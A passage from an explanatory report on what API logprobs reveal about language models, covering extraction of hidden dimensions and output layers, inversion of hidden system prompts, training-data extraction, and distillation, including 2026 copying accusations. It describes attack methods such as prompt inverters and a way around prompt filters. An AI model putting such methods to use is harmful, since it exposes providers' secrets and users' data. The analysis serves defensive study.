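An attacker needs more logits per prompt than the model has hidden dimensions, so a provider could set a rate limit on logit-bias requests for any one prompt that keeps attackers below that number. However, if the provider based the limit on the model's actual hidden dimension, anyone who found the limit would learn roughly what the dimension was. An attacker could also spread requests over many accounts, so the provider would have to track all users' prompts together, which is itself a privacy risk. Software that looks for suspicious query patterns has similar problems, and attackers have often evaded earlier versions.

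Adding noise to the logits makes the recovered matrix less accurate, but it also makes the logprobs less accurate for everyone else. The noise would have to be the same whenever a user repeated a prompt, or the user could average it out. Rounding the model's weights, which many providers already do to save memory, isn't enough to conceal the hidden dimension. When the researchers reduced LLaMA 7B from 16 bits per weight to 8 and then to 4, they found the same hidden dimension with the same number of queries.

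The most thorough defence is to change the model so that its logits no longer follow the pattern. Carlini and colleagues considered replacing the last layer with two layers and a nonlinear step between them. The first layer's output would have to be wider than the vocabulary, so a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would need more than 10 billion weights for its final layer alone. Finlayson and colleagues suggest designs that read and write individual bytes instead of tokens. There are 256 possible bytes, fewer than the hidden dimensions of a large model, so the logits would not follow the pattern. But the provider would have to train a new model.

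A provider can also easily hide the model's width, but only its width, by adding extra columns to the output matrix and feeding them random noise too weak to affect the text. When Carlini and colleagues did this to GPT-2 Small, its hidden dimension appeared to be 1,024 instead of 768.

Most of these options matter less for reasoning models, many of which don't accept logit bias at all.

### Number formats from 20 logprobs

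Zhang and colleagues later extracted a different detail without using logit bias. Computers store numbers in formats of differing precision, such as FP32, which uses 32 bits per number, and BF16, which uses 16. Just above 1, neighbouring BF16 values are about 0.008 apart, compared with about 0.0000001 for FP32. If a model computes its logits in BF16, every logit must be one of these more widely spaced values.

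The software turns logits into logprobs by subtracting the same number from each. That number is more precise than BF16 allows, so the logprobs are not on the BF16 grid, but adding it back returns them to the grid. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, three of the logprobs are −1.0124, −2.3718 and −2.8288. Adding 3.1374 to each gives 2.125, 0.7656 and 0.3086, which are the BF16 values 17/8, 49/64 and 79/256 to four decimal places.

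An outsider doesn't know the number 3.1374 in advance but can search for it. If the model used BF16, the first logit must be one of 65,536 values, which leaves at most that many candidates to check and takes milliseconds. If one candidate shifts all 20 logprobs back to BF16 values, the model almost certainly used BF16 or something coarser.

The researchers sent 100 simple prompts to each of ten OpenAI and Google models. GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and the Gemini 2.0 models appeared to use FP32 for their logits, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 appeared to use BF16. For every model, at least 97 of the 100 prompts indicated the same format.

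The BF16 results are more convincing than the FP32 ones. Twenty unrelated numbers are very unlikely to all fall on a coarse grid by chance, but a model can look like FP32 for several reasons. For example, any FP32 calculation on the logits before the softmax, such as rescaling them, would destroy the grid. The method also can't show what format the rest of the model uses, since formats can differ between layers.

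Adding a little random noise to the logprobs would defeat this method completely, and Zhang and colleagues describe the leak as relatively minor. They wrote that the method was safe to publish because no current frontier model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic still exposed logprobs. In fact, OpenAI allowed them for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 with reasoning switched off.

### Learning a whole model from its logits

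The low-dimensional pattern in the 2024 attacks concerns one token at a time. In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) looked for a similar pattern over longer stretches of text by building large tables of logits. Each row was the beginning of a text, each column was a possible continuation followed by one more token, and each entry was the logit of that last token. In a wide range of open models, a table of much lower rank closely approximated the original. The output matrix can't explain this, because it limits only the logits for the next token.

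They used the pattern to generate text. They wrote a prompt's row as a combination of the rows for unrelated prompts, some of them nonsense. They then queried the model only on those unrelated prompts, combined its logits in the same proportions, and got a coherent continuation of the original prompt. They note that someone might use this to get around prompt filters.

Six weeks later, *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) proved that an efficient algorithm can learn any model with a strong enough pattern of this kind. The algorithm creates a new model that produces nearly the same texts with nearly the same probabilities, but it doesn't reveal the original's weights.

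The algorithm describes each text as a mixture of a few reference texts, much as the bottom list in the toy example was a mixture of the other two. It then checks the description against logits for sampled continuations. When a check fails, the algorithm adds that continuation to a list the description must match, and starts again. In a model with rank d, a description can be wrong in only d independent directions, so the checks can fail only about d times at each position in the text.

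*Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (Liu and Moitra, 2024) proved an earlier theorem for models whose probabilities have low rank. Golowich and colleagues argue that modern language models do not come close to meeting this condition, because the likely continuations of two different texts hardly overlap. Their own condition, which concerns logits, is more realistic but still far from what they measured.

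In tests on OLMo2-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, the error of the low-rank table fell roughly as d to the power −0.1, where d is the table's rank, so doubling the rank reduced the error by about 7%. For the theorem to guarantee anything useful, the error has to be below about d to the power −9.5. An error that fell at that rate would shrink by a factor of about 700 with each doubling.

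The theorem also assumes an API that lets the user submit any sequence of tokens and returns the logprob of every token in the vocabulary. The algorithm's queries join the start of one sampled text to part of another, with an arbitrary token in between. Commercial APIs return at most 20 logprobs, and many no longer allow prefilling. Golowich and colleagues show that sampled tokens could replace logits, but the number of samples may grow exponentially with the range of the logits. They leave open whether an efficient method exists.

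Even with such an API, the guarantee would be of little practical use. The bound on the number of queries grows with the 13th power of the text's length and the 4th power of the vocabulary size. For texts of 100 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000, those two factors alone come to 10⁴⁶. This is an upper limit, and a practical version might need far fewer queries. A simplified version was tested on a tiny model that writes children's stories. The copy produced readable text with some strange sentences, such as "One day was a little girl". The test model was far less capable than a frontier model, but the result shows that the idea isn't purely theoretical.

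### How much the secrets are worth

Revealing a model's hidden dimension gives away little. It indicates the model's rough size, which a competitor might want to know, but the competitor would still lack the training data, the methods and nearly all the weights. Developers of open-weight models already publish this number. Finlayson and colleagues argue that knowing it wouldn't help a competitor improve its own model, and that the benefits to users outweigh the harm. For example, users can detect when a provider has changed a model, because the pattern in its logits works as a signature. They saw no need for providers to change their APIs.

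Carlini and colleagues thought that knowing the last layer might make other attacks easier, but they didn't test this. They also left open whether the attack was any more dangerous than imitating a model from its answers, which rivals could already do. Complete lists of logits may be more useful to an attacker than the last layer's matrix, because they can also help with imitating the model and recovering hidden prompts.

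The known attacks on parameters are a weak reason to withhold a short list of logprobs. The 2024 attacks needed thousands of logits per prompt, and a provider can prevent attackers from getting that many by removing logit bias and keeping the list short. Adding noise can hide the number format. A provider might still worry about undiscovered attacks, with some reason, since OpenAI and Google offered logprobs and logit bias together until researchers showed them the problem. But the same worry applies to text, which providers have to release to sell a model.

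## What do token probabilities reveal about prompts and training data?

A model computes its logits from all the text in its context, which often includes text the user can't see. A company that runs a customer-service chatbot, for instance, usually begins each conversation with a system prompt, hidden instructions about the bot's role and limits. Token probabilities can leak these instructions. They can also help show which books or emails a developer trained the model on, and how readily the model will reproduce them. Plain-text replies leak some of the same information, so a provider needs to weigh how much more the probabilities reveal.

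### How hidden prompts affect the probabilities

Suppose a system prompt tells a chatbot to talk like a pirate, and a user asks for the capital of France in one word. The chatbot may reply "Paris", as it would have without the instruction. But the model will probably have given "Arr" a much higher probability than usual, and someone who can see the whole distribution may be able to infer the instruction from that.

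In *Language Model Inversion*, Morris and colleagues tested how long a word in a text continues to affect a model's next-token probabilities. They took 100 passages from Wikipedia, replaced one word in the first sentence of each with a synonym, and compared the probabilities before and after. When the replaced word was far back in the text, the probabilities of likely tokens barely changed, but many of the tiny probabilities still shifted. The full distribution therefore held information about a word that no longer had any noticeable effect on the output.

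The researchers trained a second model, called an inverter, to predict the prompt from these traces. They ran about 2.3 million prompts through Llama 2 7B, recorded the next-token probabilities for each, and used this data to train T5, a small language model, as the inverter. T5 normally takes a sequence of words, each represented as a list of numbers, so they cut each prompt's 32,000 log probabilities into 42 pieces and gave them to T5 as if they were 42 words.

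The inverter recovered 27% of new prompts word for word from the base model and 23% from the chat version. Many of its other guesses had the right structure but the wrong details. For example, it turned a question about *Of Mice and Men* and the Nobel Prize into one about *The Catcher in the Rye* and the Pulitzer Prize.

A similar inverter that used the chat model's replies instead of its probabilities recovered no prompts exactly. In this comparison, probabilities revealed far more than text did, but later methods that use text have done much better than this early attempt.

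### Using several tokens at once

The 2023 inverter used the probabilities for a single token. Using the probabilities for more tokens helps because a model tends to echo its prompt as it replies, and may not echo some parts until later in the reply. In one case, an inverter could recover the word "afraid" from a prompt only after the model had written "fear". The amount of data makes this difficult, since the full distributions for just 16 tokens of a Llama 2 reply contain 512,000 numbers.

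In *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) got around this by using the same pattern that exposes a model's hidden dimension. In a model with 4,096 hidden dimensions, about 4,200 logprobs hold essentially all the information in the full list of 32,000. Compressing each distribution this way let them give their inverter the distributions for 64 tokens of a reply.

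They compared it with the 2023 inverter and with Output2prompt, a text-based method that Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov published in 2024. The table gives the share of prompts to Llama 2 Chat that each method recovered word for word.

| Prompts | Text (Output2prompt) | Probabilities for 1 token (2023) | Probabilities for 64 tokens (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General instructions | 21% | 23% | 51% |
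| Coding tasks | 17% | 8% | 60% |
| Requests from Anthropic's safety data | 1% | 7% | 13% |

An attacker with full probabilities could recover more than twice as many general instructions as one with only text, and more than three times as many coding prompts. But a commercial API's list of 20 logprobs is far too short for this method, and Morris and colleagues found that their inverter did poorly until it had almost the entire distribution. Attackers could once use logit bias to recover the missing probabilities, but Nazir and colleagues acknowledge that removing that setting blocks their attack.

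An inverter also works best on the model that supplied its training data. Nazir and colleagues trained one on Llama 2 Chat and tried it on a model from Mistral. They measured token F1, a score from 0 to 100 for how many tokens the guess and the true prompt have in common, and their inverter got 38 to Output2prompt's 61. An attacker would therefore want to train on the target itself. For gpt-3.5-turbo, Nazir and colleagues say the attacker would need about 4,600 logprobs per token. A training set like theirs, with 2 million prompts and 16 tokens of reply to each, would then take about 150 billion logprobs.

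System prompts were harder to recover than ordinary ones. On one collection of system prompts, the new inverter had a token F1 score of 38, compared with 25 for Output2prompt. On another, the scores were 34 and 32, so the probabilities made almost no difference. Nazir and colleagues think system prompts are harder to recover because post-training teaches models not to reveal them. This training may also explain why newer models seem harder to invert. With 32 tokens of reply, a version of their inverter recovered 45% of general instructions from Llama 2 Chat but only 33% from Llama 3 Instruct.

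Developers who call an API usually write the system prompt themselves, so they have nothing to recover with such an attack. The leak matters when the provider adds its own instructions or when an app passes logprobs on to its users.

### Recovering prompts from text alone

Morris and colleagues concluded in 2023 that the only foolproof way to protect a prompt was to return only text and set the temperature to 0, so that nobody could estimate the probabilities by sampling. Later work suggests that even this would not fully protect a prompt, because a single reply can be enough to reconstruct much of it.

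In *PTP*, Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write backwards, from the end of a reply into the prompt that came before it. On 100 short prompts to Qwen3-0.6B, a very small chat model, it got a token F1 of 64, compared with 21 for Output2prompt. It scored only 12 on replies from the larger Llama 2 7B Chat. *PTP* also reports an "exact match" score of 65 for Qwen, but this can't be the share of prompts recovered word for word. Each of those prompts would have a token F1 of 100, so the average would be at least 65, not 64.

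*An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (Ye, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tests an attacker who sees only text but has a copy of the model's weights, as anyone could with an open-weight model. This attacker recovered 10% of user prompts exactly from one reply each, and 0.4% of system prompts from several replies. These figures understate the leak, because someone copying a rival's chatbot needs the substance of its instructions much more than the exact wording. GPT-4o, used in place of a human judge, scored the reconstructed system prompts 94 out of 100. An attacker may not even need an inverter, since Suhail and colleagues cite earlier work in which simple requests got deployed models to reveal their system prompts.

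Activations reveal much more than text or probabilities do. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) describes a way to reconstruct a prompt exactly, one token at a time, from a single layer's activations, without training an inverter.

### What a one-word answer reveals about an image

Some models accept images as well as text, and their logits can carry details of an image that are unrelated to the question asked about it. In *What do your logits know?*, researchers at Apple showed pictures to three open-weight models and asked questions such as "Is there a blue cylinder in the image? Reply in one word". They then trained simple classifiers to predict other facts about the picture from the logits for that one word.

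One classifier had to tell whether a photograph included a person, which none of its test questions had asked. A second test used computer-generated scenes of coloured shapes, and a classifier had to name the colour of the shape in the question. The question sometimes gave the colour, so this test is weaker evidence of a leak. The ranges in the table cover the three models.

| What the classifier could see | Is there a person? (chance: 50%) | What colour is the shape? (chance: 12%) |
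|---|---|---|
| Top 2 logits | 50% | 14% |
| Top 20 logits | 58–62% | 36–56% |
| Several hundred logits | 90–92% | 78–85% |
| Activations at the best layer | 93–94% | 78–85% |

Several hundred logits revealed nearly as much as the model's activations. The top 20 gave only a weak hint about whether there was a person in the photograph. In two further tests on the coloured shapes, the classifiers beat chance after training on as few as 100 queries, and improved little after about 5,000.

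Whoever sends a picture to a model already has the picture, so the leak affects other people mainly when the logprobs are shared or stored without it. For example, a company might delete its customers' photographs for privacy but keep the logprobs in its records.

### Testing whether a text was in the training data

Training raises the probability that a model gives to the texts it learns from. A membership inference test uses this to judge whether a particular text was in the training data. The simplest version averages the logprobs of a passage's tokens and treats a high average as a sign that the model was trained on the passage. This produces false positives for predictable writing, such as a standard email disclaimer, because almost any model will give it a high probability.

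Better tests correct for how predictable the text is. One compares the model's score with the score from a reference model that hasn't trained on the passage. Another adjusts for how much file-compression software can shrink the passage, since repetitive text compresses well. Liu and colleagues tried four tests on a copy of GPT-2 they had trained further on emails from the energy company Enron, and the comparison with a reference model worked best. Short passages are hard to judge with any of these tests because the same few words often appear both inside and outside the training data.

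All these tests need the probabilities of words that the tester chooses. Few commercial APIs still provide these, but anyone can compute them for an open-weight model.

Evidence that a model was trained on a passage doesn't mean that the model will reproduce it. Suppose training raises the passage's probability from 10⁻³⁰ to 10⁻²⁰. That ten-billion-fold increase is strong evidence that the model has seen the passage, but the model will practically never write it by chance. If training instead raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.6, the evidence is weak, but the model will write the passage more often than not.

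Liu and colleagues use this distinction to criticise a common way of protecting training data. Differential privacy is a training method that adds noise to limit how much any one text can affect the model. A number called ε sets the limit, and a smaller ε is stricter. If p₀ is the chance of guessing a passage without the model, the chance p₁ of getting it with the model's help is, leaving out a small error term, at most:

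p₁ ≤ e^ε / (e^ε − 1 + 1/p₀)

At ε = 1, a passage whose p₀ is one in a million has a p₁ below three in a million. But if p₀ is 0.5, p₁ can be as high as 0.73. The guarantee holds in both cases, but in the second it does little to stop the model from reproducing a well-known copyrighted passage.

### Measuring memorisation without generating text

The chance that a model reproduces a passage in one attempt is the product of the probabilities of the passage's tokens, each given all the text before it. Suppose a novel includes the words "The lighthouse keeper counted seven grey gulls". A tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability of each of the other four in turn, treating each word as one token.

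| Next word in the novel | Probability | Logprob | Rank among all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| counted | 0.90 | −0.11 | 1 |
| seven | 0.80 | −0.22 | 1 |
| grey | 0.95 | −0.05 | 1 |
| gulls | 0.40 | −0.92 | 2 |
| All four | 0.27 | −1.30 | |

The model will complete the sentence correctly about 27% of the time. If p is the chance of success in one attempt, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 96% for ten attempts. The tester can calculate both figures without generating any text.

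A test that looks only at generated text can miss memorisation. Many researchers test at a temperature of 0. If "birds" had a probability of 0.50 in this example, the model would write "birds" every time, and the test would show no memorisation. Sampling at a normal temperature would reveal it here, but quickly becomes impractical for longer passages. A 50-token passage comes up about once in 194 attempts if each token has a probability of 0.9, and about once in 10¹⁵ if each has a probability of 0.5.

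### How easily could someone extract a text through an API?

Liu and colleagues wanted to know the worst that could happen, so they imagined an attacker who knows the passage already and can choose the best sampling settings for every token. To get "gulls", this attacker would limit the model to its top two tokens and raise the temperature until both were almost equally likely, for a probability of about 1/2. For the other three words, limiting the model to its top token makes success certain. In general, the attacker can get a token of rank r with a probability of up to 1/r, so the chance for a whole passage is at most:

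1/r₁ × 1/r₂ × … × 1/rₗ

For the lighthouse sentence, this gives 1/2, or two attempts on average. Liu and colleagues express the result as a security level, b, where the easiest protected passage of a given length takes at least 2ᵇ attempts on average. The lighthouse sentence has a b of 1. No real attacker could do this well, because they would need to know each token's rank in advance.

By this measure, this ideal attacker could extract 20% of the passages in a collection of books from Llama 3.1 8B, given 2³² (about 4 billion) attempts per passage. The figure fell to 0.4% for a version of the model trained to follow instructions and to avoid copying text verbatim, and to 0.03% with limits on the API as well. In another comparison, code and books were easier to extract than other kinds of training text.

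The drop from 0.4% to 0.03% is hard to read as a measure of what providers gain by hiding probabilities, because the attacker's advantage in the formula comes from controlling how the model samples. Seeing the logprobs plays no direct part, but limits on sampling can prevent extraction. When Liu and colleagues restricted Llama 3.1 8B to its top 40 tokens, only about 1.5% of passages from a set of web pages were extractable even with 100,000 attempts. Any passage with a token ranked outside the top 40 could never appear.

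Text-only access doesn't keep training data safe either. Liu and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models returned emails, code and long passages from their training data as ordinary text, in some cases after a prompt that just repeated one word. Logprobs don't change what a model writes, so they add less to this risk than full distributions add to the risk of exposing prompts. They are mainly useful to an attacker for picking out, from a large amount of generated text, the parts the model has probably memorised. The attacker doesn't need to know what the training data contains, and needs only the logprob of each chosen token, so shortening the top-k list wouldn't prevent this. Token probabilities can also help attackers search for inputs that defeat a model's safeguards.

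Authors and auditors can use the same calculations. A novelist can run a whole book through an open-weight model once and find every passage the model is likely to reproduce. Older tests often cut a book into fixed blocks and could miss a memorised passage that spanned two blocks, whereas Liu and colleagues' method checks every starting point. A high probability doesn't prove that the developer trained on the book, because the researchers also found easily extractable passages in texts outside the training data. The novelist would need to compare the result with that of a model that couldn't have seen the book.

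## Does hiding token probabilities stop rivals from copying a model?

A company can acquire the abilities of a rival's model without its weights by sending the model many questions, saving the replies, and training its own model to produce similar ones. In this process, called distillation, the model that answers is the teacher and the model that learns from the answers is the student. Developers routinely distil their own large models into cheaper versions. Providers worry about competitors distilling their models without permission, and token probabilities could make each reply more useful to those competitors.

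### What a student learns from one token

The training software compares the student's next-token prediction with a target. It then pushes each token's logit up or down in proportion to the target probability minus the student's current probability.

Suppose the teacher gives "Paris" a probability of 0.665, "Lyon" 0.245 and "a" 0.090, as in the opening section's example, while an untrained student gives each 1/3. A copier who has the teacher's probabilities can use them as the student's training target, while a copier who has only text must use a target of 1 for the token the teacher happened to pick and 0 for the others.

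| Token | Push from the full distribution | Push if the text shows "Paris" | Push if the text shows "a" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | +0.332 | +0.667 | −0.333 |
| Lyon | −0.088 | −0.333 | −0.333 |
| a | −0.243 | −0.333 | +0.667 |

If the text shows "Paris", the student overshoots and learns nothing about the difference between "Lyon" and "a". About one time in eleven, the text shows "a" and the student moves the wrong way. Over many draws these errors cancel out, and the average push matches the second column. The full distribution therefore gives the same average push as sampled tokens, but with less noise, so the student needs fewer examples.

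The copier doesn't have to repeat the same question to average out the noise, because the noise also averages out across different questions. In pretraining, models likewise learn good probabilities from enough books, even though each book shows only one next word at each point.

The argument for withholding probabilities is that each reply then teaches the copier's model, the student, less. In *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, notes that a student's abilities depend partly on how many outputs the copier can get from the teacher. With less to learn from each reply, the copier would need more of them, and would have to pay for them and avoid detection for longer. The argument requires probabilities to be useful for copying, but not essential.

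A large company can easily afford the extra replies. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Anthropic's Claude Fable cost $50 per million output tokens, so a billion tokens would cost $50,000. Detection is probably a bigger obstacle, since a provider can ban accounts that send suspicious numbers of requests.

### What a top-k list leaves undetermined

With only a top-k list, the copier has to guess the rest of the distribution. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access*, worked out exactly how much such a list leaves open. They started with an API that returns the raw logits of the top k tokens. For one position in a text, the uncertainty is:

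U = (V − K) · eᵗ / (Z + (V − K) · eᵗ)

The vocabulary has V tokens, of which K are on the list and V − K are hidden. The lowest logit on the list is t, and Z is the sum of the exponentials of the logits on the list.

The formula follows from the softmax calculation. A hidden token's logit can't be higher than t, or the token would be on the list, but it could be low enough that the token's probability is close to zero. The exponentials of the hidden logits therefore sum to between 0 and (V − K) · eᵗ, and the hidden tokens' share of the total probability is between 0 and U. U is also the largest possible distance between two distributions that fit the same list, measured as the amount of probability that must be moved to turn one distribution into the other.

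Suppose an API shows logits of 2 for "Paris" and 1 for "Lyon" and hides the logit for "a", the only other token in the vocabulary. Z is 7.389 + 2.718 = 10.107, and U is 2.718 / 12.825, or 0.212, so the user knows only that the probability of "a" is between 0 and 0.212. With the same two logits and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, U would be above 0.9999, because each of the 99,998 hidden tokens could be as likely as "Lyon".

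Nie and colleagues calculated U at 3,200 positions in the prompts of a small model with a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens. The average was 0.908 for a list of 20 tokens and 0.809 for a list of 100. These figures, which suggest that top-k lists are very protective, apply only when the API returns unnormalised scores. OpenAI and Google have returned true logprobs, which also reveal the hidden tokens' combined probability. For the same model and a list of 20, that probability averaged 0.176, so the copier gets the exact probabilities of the listed tokens, which make up the other 82% on average.

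A copier who has the model that the teacher was fine-tuned from can narrow down the hidden logits further. If fine-tuning raised no hidden logit by more than 1, the average U for raw scores falls from 0.908 to 0.492. But fine-tuning changed this teacher too much for that assumption to hold, and even a limit of 5 failed at 21% of positions.

### Copying a small model's maths ability

Nie and colleagues also tested how much ability a student could acquire with different kinds of access. They made the teacher by fine-tuning Qwen3-0.6B, an Alibaba model with about 0.6 billion parameters, on GSM8K, a collection of school maths word problems with worked solutions. This raised its score on 500 test problems from 4.0% to 44.6%. Each student started as Qwen3-0.6B without the fine-tuning, and the researchers measured how much of the 40.6-point gain it recovered. The table gives averages over three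 training runs.

| What the student trained on | Test score | Share of the gain recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia text, with no teacher | 7.4% | 8% |
| Teacher's top-k scores on maths questions | 8.8% | 12% |
| Teacher's full logits on maths questions | 26.9% | 56% |
| 2,000 solutions written by the teacher | 43.0% | 96% |
| Teacher's solutions and logits together | 45.7% | 103% |

Training a student on top-k scores worked hardly better than giving it no teacher. Training on full logits worked much better, so hiding most of the distribution did hold back a student that had nothing else to learn from. But training on plain text worked far better than either. A student trained on 2,000 worked solutions, without any probabilities, almost matched its teacher.

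The students that learned from scores were at an unusual disadvantage because they saw the teacher's scores for tokens in the questions but never saw a solution. Customers of a real API, by contrast, always get the text of the reply and sometimes get logprobs for it. Nie and colleagues point out that someone who can read logits can build up whole solutions by repeatedly picking a token, adding it to the text and querying the model again, which amounts to having the text.

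A provider's choice is closer to the last two rows, which compare text alone with text plus scores. The scores added 2.7 points, but this isn't a clean test of API logprobs, because the student that had both also trained on Wikipedia text. The text-only student was also already near the teacher's level, so the scores had little room to help. The companies' argument is about how many replies a copier needs, which Nie and colleagues didn't test. Researchers could test it by giving students 100, 500 or 1,000 solutions, with and without logprobs, and seeing how many each needs to perform equally well.

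### Why a close match can still be bad at maths

The researchers also used KL divergence to measure how closely each student's probabilities matched the teacher's. KL divergence is the average difference between the two models' logprobs, weighted by the teacher's probabilities, and it is 0 only when the two distributions are identical. The researchers measured it on Wikipedia text and reported how much each student closed the gap between a student with no teacher and the teacher itself.

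The student trained on full logits for the maths questions closed 99% of this gap but recovered only 56% of the ability. Another student, trained on full logits for Wikipedia text, closed 97% of the gap and recovered 15% of the ability. One method that used only top-k scores on Wikipedia text produced a worse match than using no teacher, yet recovered 28% of the ability.

A student can match the teacher closely on text that doesn't require the skill being copied. Fine-tuning for maths, for example, changes how a model continues a maths solution, and a student can imitate the teacher's predictions on encyclopedia articles without learning this. The average also gives no extra weight to the tokens that decide whether an answer is right. Most tokens in a solution are routine, but choosing "minus" where the teacher would choose "plus" ruins the answer. A student with a 1% chance of a fatal mistake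 at every token would finish a 100-token solution without one only 37% of the time.

The method that recovered 28% also distorted the probabilities of unlikely tokens while preserving the teacher's most likely token. In a comparison using lists of 20 tokens, its top token matched the teacher's 81% of the time, compared with 76% for a method with a better overall match. The researchers tested by taking the most likely token at each step, so matching that token would have helped more than matching the rest of the distribution.

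The results were different for code. After fine-tuning on short programming tasks, another teacher passed 29% of tests, up from 2%. Students recovered 46% of that gain from top-k scores and 44% from full logits, so hiding all but the top-k scores made no measurable difference. Students trained on generated programs recovered the whole gain.

These results come from a very small model and two narrow skills, and the student had an easy task because it began as an exact copy of the teacher's starting point. Competitors usually start from a different model, which may also split text into different tokens. In that case the teacher's probabilities don't line up with the student's vocabulary, though the teacher's text can still be used as it is. When Nie and colleagues used a larger Qwen model to teach the 0.6-billion-parameter one, training on top-k scores no longer brought the student closer to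 the teacher than training without a teacher did. They didn't measure how much ability the student acquired.

### Accusations of copying through APIs without logprobs

In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of copying Claude, whose API has never returned logprobs. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) alleges that they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* quotes a letter OpenAI had sent to a US congressional committee eleven days earlier, accusing DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American models.

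In a June letter to US lawmakers, Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June to operators affiliated with Alibaba, according to Lawfare. In September, Anthropic gave much larger figures in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which accuses seven Chinese companies.

| Company | Exchanges alleged by Anthropic | Period or date of announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July 2026 |
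| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Announced February 2026 |
| Moonshot AI | Over 23 million | May to July 2026 |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Announced February 2026 |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Announced February 2026 |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July 2026 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July 2026 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April 2026 |

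These totals don't measure how many training examples each company obtained. Anthropic says that Zhipu used most of its exchanges during one ten-day period to clean up material it had already collected. It also alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers, and kept exchanges for training.

The seventh company, SenseTime, allegedly bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, which doesn't require an account with Anthropic. If the allegations are right, the lack of logprobs didn't deter very large attempts at copying. But the allegations don't show whether the companies would have needed fewer exchanges if Anthropic had provided logprobs.

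### How strong is the evidence?

Anthropic said in February that it had identified the three companies with "high confidence" from internet addresses, details attached to the requests, and information from other companies. It described some of the signs, such as MiniMax allegedly moving nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. But it didn't publish the data outsiders would need to check these claims. It also had an interest in the outcome, because it competes with the companies and used the same post to argue for export controls on advanced chips.

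TechInformed reported that none of the three had responded publicly when it published its article. Liu (2026) reported for CNN, in *Are China’s ‘AI tigers’ cheating?*, that DeepSeek had not commented publicly on OpenAI's accusations either. Alibaba had not replied to the Chinese newspaper Global Times when Chen and Zhang (2026) covered the June letter in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. They quoted Tian Feng, a former dean of a research institute at SenseTime, who called the accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Anthropic accused SenseTime three months later.

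A White House official, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable to build its Kimi K3 model, Quartz (2026) reported. China's Ministry of Commerce responded in July, in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), that the US accusations "lack any actual evidence". It pointed to the very short time between the release of American models and Chinese ones. That is a reasonable objection to the idea that Chinese companies copy each finished model from scratch, but a weaker one to the idea that they use American models' answers in one stage of training, which can take much less time.

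Support for the accusations has also come from outside the companies. Helen Toner, a researcher on US-China competition in AI and a former member of OpenAI's board, told the US Senate in April that there was "strong evidence" of distillation by Chinese companies (Toner, 2026). In September, three US security agencies (the NSA, CISA and the FBI) named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' strategy and said the Chinese government was probably aware of it.

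The advisory says DeepSeek distilled a list of models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. But the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, months after the first versions of R1 and V3. DeepSeek may have used them for later versions, or the agencies may have merged several campaigns into one. Either way, the list doesn't reliably show which models DeepSeek used to train the first version of R1.

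Several American companies and agencies have reported that Chinese companies sent large numbers of requests to American models, so the evidence for this is fairly strong. There is much less evidence about how much the Chinese companies gained. Anthropic says that in its own research, distillation produced significant improvements with fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected. That makes a benefit plausible, but doesn't show how much worse Kimi K3 or Alibaba's Qwen models would have been without Claude.

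### Why providers hide the reasoning

A student model usually learns far more from a reasoning trace than from the probabilities of the final answer. If it is trained only on the answer to a maths problem, such as 72, it learns little about how to solve the next one. A 500-token trace shows each step of the method, and each token is another training target. Nie and colleagues' student models learned from text of this kind, although the teacher model's working was in its visible answer.

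Logprobs for the answer add little information beyond the reasoning trace, because they are usually close to 0 once the model has finished reasoning. Logprobs for the trace would be more informative, but a provider that hides the trace also hides its logprobs.

As Nie and colleagues note, DeepSeek showed in 2025 that a student model can acquire reasoning ability through ordinary fine-tuning on traces from its R1 model, without logits. The Frontier Model Forum calls traces a "prime target" for copiers. In September, Anthropic gave a further reason to protect them. It argued that reasoning ability improves performance on nearly every task, and said that in its research, distilling a frontier model could help another model acquire dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the exchanges contained little about those subjects.

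Anthropic now summarises Claude's reasoning to make copied transcripts less useful for training, but it acknowledges that some companies recovered part of the reasoning it had tried to hide.

Even if a company hid everything else, rivals could still see its model's replies. Customers want code that runs, explanations they can follow and solutions they can check, all of which are useful for training another model. In its February letter, OpenAI also describes Chinese companies moving beyond collecting traces to combining generated data, large-scale data cleaning and training on preferences between answers. Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek used Claude to grade answers against a marking scheme, which could provide useful feedback for training a student model even if each reply were only a score.

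### Changing the text to make it less useful

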